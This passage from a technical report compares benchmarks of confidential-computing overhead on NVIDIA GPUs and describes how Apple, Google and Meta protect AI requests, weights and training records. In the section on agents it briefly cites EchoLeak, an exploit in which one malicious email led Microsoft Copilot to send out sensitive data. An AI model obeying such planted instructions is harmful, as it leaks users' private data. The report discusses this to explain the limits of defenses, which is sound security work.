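| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Under 1% less output in the main test, 6.5% in the worst case |
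| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 2.8% to 3.6% less output |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Steps take 11% to 13% longer |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Steps take 24% longer |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They did not test whether the protection works, and they left out traffic between servers. They attribute the slowdowns to a fixed delay for each operation between the VM and the GPU, and to NVLink being slower when encrypted.

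### Twelve microseconds per command

Most commands to the GPU start one of the small programs that make up a model's layers. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command with protection off and 15.7 with it on. Encryption takes little of the added time. In one decode test, it used 0.5% of the processor's time.

Software can avoid most of the delay with a CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of commands and replays it with a single command. To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote a test program that imitates a decode step with 181 commands:

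| How the program sends its commands | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms per step | 6.36 ms per step |
| As one graph | 2.50 ms per step | 2.59 ms per step |

Real servers often group only some of their commands. vLLM, another serving program, splits its graph at every attention layer. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch of eight, its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so the time per step rose from 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms to 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms. At 12 microseconds per command, the extra 2.28 ms corresponds to 190 commands. Asad and Grunseid report about 185 because they use the unrounded figure of 12.25 microseconds. They calculated this number from the measured speeds, so the match is weaker evidence than a separate count of the commands would be.

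The same calculation works less well for Asad and Grunseid's own test program. When the program sent 181 commands one at a time, protection added 3.7 ms, or about 20 microseconds per command. The calculation assumes 12 microseconds per command, which accounts for only about 60% of the added time. But Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command when eight GPUs were grouped together.

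*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also found that the delay per command varies. On B300s, a command took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it, and the overhead roughly doubled with several GPUs instead of one. Verma and Drean did not see that jump on Hopper and could not explain it.

Command overhead matters less with larger batches, because each step does more arithmetic while the number of commands stays about the same. In the vLLM example, the extra 2.28 ms lengthened the step by half. Asad and Grunseid project that this increase will fall toward 15% at the batch sizes that commercial services use.

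### When the GPU has to wait for a copy

After each decode step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the VM. On an ordinary GPU, the software prepares the next step while this copy runs. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish before it can continue, so the GPU sits idle between steps.

Losing the overlap between steps explains Qwen3-8B's large slowdown. With 64 requests in progress, the GPU was busy 74% of the time with protection off and 57% with it on, and output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Nemotron slowed much less because its design requires each step to finish before the next begins, so its steps did not overlap even with protection off.

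NVIDIA's patch hands the copy to a separate thread, which waits while the main program continues. Asad and Grunseid write that this cuts the single-GPU loss from between 35% and 39% to under 1%, but the first figure comes from Qwen3-8B and the second from Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model takes longer per step, so a fixed delay would slow it by a smaller percentage even without the patch. Better evidence that the patch works is a single-GPU test they report, in which it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching the speed without protection.

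Yin and Wang, who work at Phala Network, attribute the slowdown to small copies rather than to commands. In their slowest well-controlled test on a B300, vLLM's output rate fell by 26% with protection on. Almost all the extra time went into 1,138 calls that set aside memory and copied a small item to the GPU. The average call took 32 microseconds with protection off and 1,389 with it on. They also found that sending commands one at a time slowed vLLM equally with protection on or off, which contradicts the result from Asad and Grunseid's test program.

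The measurements by Verma and Drean support Asad and Grunseid on this point, since they also found a large delay per command. Both explanations may be right for different software. Reusing memory instead of setting it aside each time did not help Yin and Wang, so the allocation alone cannot have been the problem. Their most effective simple fix was to turn off vLLM's attempt to overlap steps:

| vLLM setting | Protection off | Protection on |
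|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

With overlap off, protection reduced speed by only about 1%. But the protected server was still 9% slower than the best unprotected one, which is the comparison a customer would make. Moving the copy to a separate thread, as NVIDIA's patch does, reduced the slowdown to 8.3% in a busier test, though Yin and Wang lost access to the machine before they could repeat that run.

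Confidential mode can increase the energy used per token, because a GPU still draws power while it waits. For Qwen3-8B, power fell by 21% but output fell by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. For Nemotron, the energy per token hardly changed. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, because a GPU draws less power when it is idle, but the Qwen3-8B figures don't support that conclusion.

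### What encrypted NVLink adds

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink speeds on four B200s:

| Exchange | Protection off | Protection on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy engine reads | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Reads by a GPU program | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |

Asad and Grunseid give the loss for the last two rows as 10%, but the speeds they report work out to losses of 16% and 13%. Either way, NVLink loses roughly 10% to 18% of its bandwidth. Short writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

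Bandwidth matters most in prefill, when the GPUs process the whole prompt. At the all-reduce speeds above, sharing the 26 GB from the earlier 10,000-token example takes 0.17 seconds instead of 0.14. In decode, the GPUs exchange results for only one token per request at each step. According to Asad and Grunseid, the delay is mostly hidden by the time the GPU spends reading its own memory.

Longer answers therefore reduce the overall loss, because they add many cheap decode steps to one expensive prefill. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. On eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests in progress, its losses were:

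| Length of answer | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The trend is clear, but each number comes from a single run. Another single run with 2,048-token answers gave 4.8%, and two sets of five repeated runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%. About 3% is therefore a better estimate than 1.1%.

**Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model** also helps, because fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce. With 2,048-token answers, protection slowed four GPUs by only 1.5%, and they still produced 94% as much output as eight. They produced 2,420 tokens per second with protection on, so two groups of four would produce about 4,840 with 64 requests in progress, compared with 3,943 for a single group of eight. This works only if the model fits on four GPUs.

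Another option is to avoid tensor parallelism in the attention layers, so that each GPU handles attention for its own requests. With this arrangement, the loss for a Qwen model fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For MiniMax with two-way tensor parallelism, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they don't isolate the effect of avoiding tensor parallelism.

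Encryption may be only part of the reason that NVLink slows down. Hopper sends data over NVLink in plaintext, yet Verma and Drean found that protection added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They attribute most of this delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware. At the Blackwell rate, the 160 all-reduces in the earlier 80-layer example would add 1.6 to 2.4 ms to each decode step. That is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's finding that MiniMax on eight GPUs lost no speed when it handled one request at a time. Their server used a custom all-reduce routine, which may avoid most of the setup.

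### Training

In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit tests, protection lengthened training steps from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a 41-billion-parameter model and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds for a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They put the slowdown at 10% to 13%, but that range excludes their 8-bit test, in which steps lengthened from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. They recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode, although 8-bit training was slightly slower on their server even without protection.

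Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential VMs, measured larger losses:

| Model and GPUs | Training all the weights | Training a small add-on (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% less throughput | 32.3% less throughput |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% less throughput | 29.7% less throughput |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. This reduces the arithmetic in each step more than it reduces the commands and copies, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

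Asad and Grunseid attribute their entire loss in training speed to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. Such encryption cannot explain the 18% loss that Verma and Drean measured on H200s, because NVLink traffic on those GPUs is plaintext. The two groups used different training software, so commands and setup may have added more overhead in Verma and Drean's tests.

Neither group measured training across several servers, where the slowdown could be much greater. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidential H100 machines exchanged data at no more than 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. At those speeds, sending 140 GB of gradients once would take 47 seconds with protection and 3.5 seconds without it. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* contrasts an inference study that found an overhead below 7% for most requests with a 2025 study of distributed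 training. Its title gives the overheads as 7% for inference and 41 times for training.

Bad configuration can greatly reduce transfer speed even within one server. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second over encrypted NVLink between two B300s. With NVLink turned off, the communication software fell back to an ordinary network protocol, and the speed dropped to about 10 MB per second.

### Why published figures differ

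*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that computation on the GPU itself lost little speed and that transfers between the CPU and GPU were the bottleneck. Later studies agree on this but report very different losses for whole services. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss than Chrapek and colleagues did on the same type of GPU.

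| Study | GPU and software | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% and 17% at fixed request rates |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM | 1% to 28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, vLLM | 30% to 48% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | About 3% in the repeated test |

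Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divided the difference between the unprotected and protected speeds by the protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as the other studies do, gives the 15% and 17% in the table.

Software probably explains most of the difference on Blackwell. Verma and Drean found that an inference server adapted to confidential mode could add as little as 1% to the time between tokens, while standard vLLM added about 30% under heavy load and over 100% under light load. Customers who use standard software will probably see more overhead than NVIDIA reports.

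Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their speed. In one comparison by Yin and Wang, the same kind of job lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step. The B300 still produced more output than the RTX Pro 6000.

The slowdown also depends on load. A server that receives few requests has spare time to absorb the delays, and Yin and Wang found a loss of only 1.1% in one such test. But each token can still take longer to reach the user, even under light load. Verma and Drean found that with a single request, the time between tokens more than doubled on eight B300s.

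Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, adds exchanges with the processor. Verma and Drean report that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. On an H100, *Here is a GIFT* (2026) reports a loss of up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, including about 2% from the paper's own security system.

The H100 studies are harder to reconcile. Chrapek and colleagues rented AMD-based machines from Microsoft and found that larger batches and longer prompts reduced the loss. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, used Intel-based machines from Google. They did not record how long transfers or commands took, so we cannot tell from their results which part of the system caused the larger loss. They found that protection reduced how many requests a server could usefully handle at once. Their larger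 model reached its maximum output at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and 40 with it off. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first, then testing with real traffic.

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its results range from 92.5% to 99%. The average loss was about 5% with 1,024-token prompts and 3% with 8,192-token prompts. Its unprotected runs also did not use SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. Customers who normally use that option could see a larger loss.

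Most of the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing and so have a reason to prefer low overheads. Phala and Tinfoil nevertheless published large slowdowns, and their results are useful because they include software that nobody had tuned for the test.

### Loading models and moving saved context

Steady-state tests leave out model loading time. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured ordinary transfers to the GPU at 55 GB per second with protection off and 11 GB per second with it on. At those speeds, a 140 GB model would take about 13 seconds to load with protection instead of 2.5, if nothing else slowed the loading.

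Software often slows the loading of a model onto a protected GPU. With vLLM's default loader, a 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300, although the transfer should take only about six. Reading the files with eight threads cut this to 57 seconds, and a loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4. Yin and Wang call the difference between the slowest and fastest times a 34-fold slowdown, but protection was on in both runs, so the figure measures the effect of the loader rather than of protection.

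Programmers normally speed up transfers by using pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, but under protection pinned transfers can be slower than ordinary ones. Verma and Drean found that protection cut pinned transfers from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, and ordinary transfers from 19.2 to 15.0.

These costs recur in services that switch models or keep cached context in main memory. In one test by Yin and Wang, restoring a cache increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off vLLM's overlapping steps reduced it to 413 ms. According to Wang and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that services that swap models had faster swaps and higher throughput without protection.

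### What TDISP should change

Gu and colleagues write that TDISP could remove the overhead of the bounce buffer and its software encryption. Transfers should then run closer to the link's normal speed, and software should again be able to copy data while it prepares the next step. Asad and Grunseid add that if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly, which would help training across servers.

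TDISP's effect on command delays is less certain. If those delays come mainly from setup in the GPU's firmware, as Verma and Drean's results suggest, NVIDIA would also have to change that firmware. TDISP would not speed up NVLink.

None of these groups measured a GPU with TDISP. Yin and Wang leave it to future work, and Asad and Grunseid describe it as a future direction. As of October 2026, *CVM-Store* (2026) says TDISP is not yet widely available in commercial hardware. Microsoft's November demonstration used network and storage hardware instead of a GPU.

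A fair test would compare TDISP with patched software. The patches already reduce the speed loss to below 1% for some single-GPU services, so TDISP can improve speed only slightly there. It can help more when a service loads models, moves cached context or trains across several servers.

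## Which AI services rely on trusted accelerators, and what can they promise?

Apple, Google and Meta process some of their users' data on protected accelerators, and cloud companies rent similar machines to other businesses. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Google's Private AI Compute does the same for Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp.

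| Service | Trusted chips | What outsiders can check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, Apple's data centers | Apple's own | Published software and a research environment | In use since 2024 |
| Apple PCC, Google Cloud | Intel TDX processor, NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, Google's Titan security chip | Open-source host software; Apple has promised the rest | In use |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP processor, Google TPU, Titan | Fingerprints of the software and a public audit report | In use |
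| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP processor, NVIDIA GPU | Software fingerprints in an outside log | In use |
| Azure confidential GPU VMs | AMD SEV-SNP processor, NVIDIA H100 | Attestation reports, which the customer verifies | On sale |
| Google Cloud confidential GPU VMs | Intel or AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 or RTX PRO 6000 | Attestation reports, which the customer verifies | H100 on sale; RTX PRO 6000 in preview as of June |
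| Google TPU 8tx | AMD EPYC processor, Google TPU | Little so far | Announced |

Anthropic's 2025 post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that keeps customers' data encrypted except inside virtual machines whose software has passed a check. The post presents the design as research, and as far as Anthropic's published work shows, the company has not put it into service.

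### Extending a confidential VM to a commercial GPU

Azure, Google Cloud and Meta pair confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. On Azure and Google Cloud, the customer supplies the VM's software and decides what evidence to demand before releasing any data. Chrapek and colleagues rented Azure's version for their H100 speed tests.

Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* announced the general availability of Google's H100 machines. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in every region where Google offers the ordinary version. According to the post, its processor uses "AMD SEV". Customers should ask which version that means, because the original SEV encrypts a VM's memory but lacks the ownership table introduced with SEV-SNP.

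Google also released open-source software that keeps a prompt encrypted from the customer's application all the way into the VM. The software relies on an attested TLS session, so its security depends on how securely the attestation evidence is bound to that session.

WhatsApp users cannot choose the VM's software, so their phones compare the software's fingerprint with a log that another company keeps. The researchers who found the relay flaw in attested TLS still consider Meta's connection vulnerable.

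### Trusting a whole server

PCC began on servers built around Apple's own chips, which combine a processor and GPU that share memory, so a prompt doesn't have to cross a PCIe link to reach the GPU. Apple doesn't need a confidential VM to keep out an untrusted host, because no separate host is supposed to exist. The phone trusts the server as a whole, and sends data only to a server that can prove it is running Apple-approved software. That software keeps no user data after it answers and gives administrators no privileged access while it runs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invites anyone to examine the system in a virtual research environment.

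Google mixes the two approaches. Confidential VMs handle a prompt first and then pass it to a locked-down TPU server. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by the security company NCC Group, describe the route:

1. The phone encrypts the prompt with a Google public key built into its software and sends it through a relay that hides its internet address.
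2. A frontend server in an AMD confidential VM receives the prompt. The matching private key stays in Google's key store, which decrypts only for a server with a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the central scheduler for Google's network, issues that token after it verifies the frontend's attestation.
4. The frontend forwards the prompt to another confidential VM, which picks a TPU server.
5. The TPU server computes the answer. A further confidential VM checks the answer against Google's policies before it returns to the phone.

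On this account, the phone does not verify the hardware evidence itself. It trusts Google's key store and Borg Prime to have done so.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform as having "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". Titan provides the starting point for attestation, only attested programs run, and nobody can open a command shell. Google publishes fingerprints of the server programs before they handle traffic. A fingerprint shows whether two copies are identical, but not what the program does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

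The audit took 100 person-days. It covered the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, but excluded AMD's confidential VM technology and the phone apps. It found that under certain conditions, timing might reveal which user was behind the relay. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue administrator should not be able to access user data, but that Google "as a whole organization" could. For example, it could have Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered frontend that copied every prompt. They call this power unavoidable, because whoever designs an accelerator can build in a way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of such methods at 100 to 10,000 times.

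As the auditors say, someone has to trust the chip's designer, but it also matters whether the designer runs the machine. When Google hosts an NVIDIA GPU, Google cannot sign new firmware for it, and NVIDIA does not control the data center. Stealing data through altered GPU firmware would therefore require the two companies to cooperate, or a flaw in the firmware. Google both designs and hosts its TPUs. Apple also designs the chips and runs the machines in its own data centers, though its users already trust Apple's chips and software in their phones.

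Trusting the whole server helps guard against attacks like the one in TDXRay, where a hostile host recovered prompts by watching how a confidential VM used memory. If the device checks all the software on the server, the operator has no unchecked host program to watch with, but this makes the trusted computing base larger.

### Apple's hybrid on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs, but Apple also, unusually, includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base. Apple cites side channels as one reason for not relying on confidential computing alone.

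Google's side of the arrangement includes a host software stack that the two companies developed together. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the stack is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple adds two defenses against false hardware evidence. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, so a genuine processor in an attacker's workshop would not be listed. It also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, to attest the software of any component that could leak user data if compromised. If one is Intel's and the other is Titan, a forged TDX quote of the kind TEE.fail produced would not be enough. Apple does not say which pair covers which component.

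These measures protect less against someone who attaches an interposer to a server already on the ledger, because the server would keep its genuine identity and the interposer need not change any firmware. The attacker would still have to run hostile host software without Titan's evidence revealing it. That should make attacks such as DDRop harder, though nobody has reported testing this.

It is also uncertain how much of the design is active. NVIDIA says that PCC now uses its GPUs, and *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in July that some features were already using Google's servers. But Apple said in June that it would add protections gradually during a summer preview. That preview has probably ended, since Apple had published its iOS 27 security notes by September 14, according to *Here's every security fix included in iOS 27 and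 iPadOS 27* (Mendes, 2026), but this does not prove that every protection is on. Apple also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live machines and update its security guide later in the year.

### TPUs, AMD GPUs and other chips

TechRadar reports that, according to Google Cloud's documentation, customers cannot currently attach a TPU to a confidential VM. The TPU 8tx, which Vahdat announced on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, should change that.

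AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). If that is correct, the TPU servers that Private AI Compute has used since 2025 presumably rely more on control of the server's software than on hardware that keeps out a hostile host.

According to AMD, as reported by TechRadar, the processor checks each 8tx TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. TDISP does this, although the article does not name the protocol. Data stays encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and AMD describes "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. This sounds like access control over plaintext, as on the H100, rather than encrypted TPU memory. TechRadar also reports that the 8tx has the same 216 GB of memory as the TPU 8t. A 140 GB model would then fit on a single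 chip and would not need the links between TPUs, which is useful because it is unclear whether the protection covers them.

Google has not given a shipping date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Therefore, no one has independently tested Google's claim of a near-zero performance penalty.

AMD makes the CPUs for most of the services in the table, but none of them uses an AMD GPU. The survey by Forough and colleagues compares six TEE platforms, and the only accelerator among them is the H100. Honeycomb's AMD graphics card and Graphcore's AI chip were only research prototypes. For now, a customer who wants to rent a protected accelerator will almost certainly get one from NVIDIA.

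### Three aims with different attackers

Companies use the same hardware to hide users' data, to protect model weights and to prove what a machine did. The attacker is different in each case, so a system that achieves one aim may fail at another.

| Aim | Attacker | What the hardware can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide user data from the operator | An administrator or a compromised hypervisor | Block the host and identify the software | Approved software may leak the data |
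| Hide weights from the host or a thief | The owner of the building, or an intruder | Limit the decryption key to approved machines | Weights can justify an expensive physical attack |
| Prove what a machine ran or trained | The machine's owner, who may lie | Sign a fingerprint of the software | Other machines may have done other work |

### When approved software leaks user data

The hardware supports the first aim best, at least against attacks from the host's software. The software inside the boundary remains a risk because it has to handle prompts in plaintext.

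Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw in PCC for which Apple paid $150,000. In a path traversal, a program accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it should be using. Attestation cannot detect such a flaw, because the server is running the software that Apple approved.

Both companies try to limit the damage from bugs. Apple handles each request's incoming network data in a separate process, restarts shared software often, and keeps the attested keys in a different confidential VM. Google blocks data from leaving through logs, monitoring and crash reports unless a rule allows it.

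An AI agent makes this harder because it is supposed to send data out, for example when it searches the web, queries a database or writes an email. Forough and colleagues note that an agent's tools and external storage often lie outside the TEE, even when the model runs inside it. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A TEE would not have stopped this, because the agent itself sent the data.

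Long-term memory adds another risk. Google's 2025 paper said that attackers could not access past data because Private AI Compute discards it when a session ends. In September, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced a persistent memory layer, which *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as planned. Even if Google encrypts this memory well, a stolen key or a software flaw could expose months of a user's history instead of a single session.

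### Sending weights to someone else's building

Encrypting a model's weights and releasing the key only to attested machines works well against a hacked hypervisor or a stolen disk. It also suits companies that want to put their models on other companies' servers.

Google intends the 8tx for this use. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install it in their own data centers, and that Google's Mark Lohmeyer argued that it lowers the risk from the people who physically run the machines. But TEE.fail and Mior both worked on Zen 5 processors, the generation that the 8tx uses, and a customer hosting the 8tx in its own data center would have the access that both attacks need. The 8tx may include defenses that Google has not described. Without them, it would make theft harder but could not rule it out if the host were determined.

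An attacker may also be able to read the model's weights by exploiting a flaw in the program that serves it. The owner therefore needs to control which programs can receive the key, and to stop releasing it to versions with known flaws.

### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Nearly all documented production use is inference. For training, Lugani and Narjala say that several organizations can pool data on protected H100s in Confidential Space, Google's product for sharing data without revealing it. They quote an executive at Duality, a Google customer, who says this lets healthcare, financial and government clients do federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares only updates. Neither Google nor Duality names a finished model or gives the size of a training run.

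Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 IDC survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production. The reported uses included model training, but the figure covers confidential computing in general, so it doesn't show how many organizations trained models on protected accelerators.

Google also intends the 8tx for fine-tuning and small-scale training. None of the operators' announcements describes training a large model from scratch under this protection. A likely reason is that large training jobs span many servers, and current confidential GPUs cannot exchange data directly with network cards.

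### Proving what a machine ran or trained

Ordinary attestation identifies the software that started, not everything it did afterwards. To prove more, the software has to keep its own records. Suppose a developer promises a regulator not to train on a certain collection of medical records:

1. The training program creates a signing key inside a confidential VM. The processor's quote covers both the program and that key.
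2. The program takes a fingerprint of the starting weights and of every data file it reads.
3. At the end, it takes a fingerprint of the finished weights and signs the whole list.
4. The regulator checks the quote, inspects the program's code, and compares the list with fingerprints of the forbidden files.

This would link a particular model to particular data. But changing one character in a file gives it a new fingerprint, so an edited copy of the medical records would go undetected. A better method is to run the regulator's search program inside the VM, where it can read the text itself and reveal only whether it found a match. A similar record could show that a service used the large model its customers paid for instead of a cheaper one.

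Neither method shows what the developer did elsewhere. The developer could train a second model on other machines and submit records only for the first. It also owns the hardware, and current processors are weakest against an attacker who does. If the developer forged even one attestation quote, the whole record could be worthless.

Policy researchers have proposed both weight protection and verification. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends confidential computing as one of several measures against theft. For verification, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could compare with a developer's training records. Shavit's scheme needs firmware that the chip's owner cannot alter, but not a confidential VM. It also calls for tracking chip ownership, which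 addresses training on undeclared machines in a way that attestation cannot.
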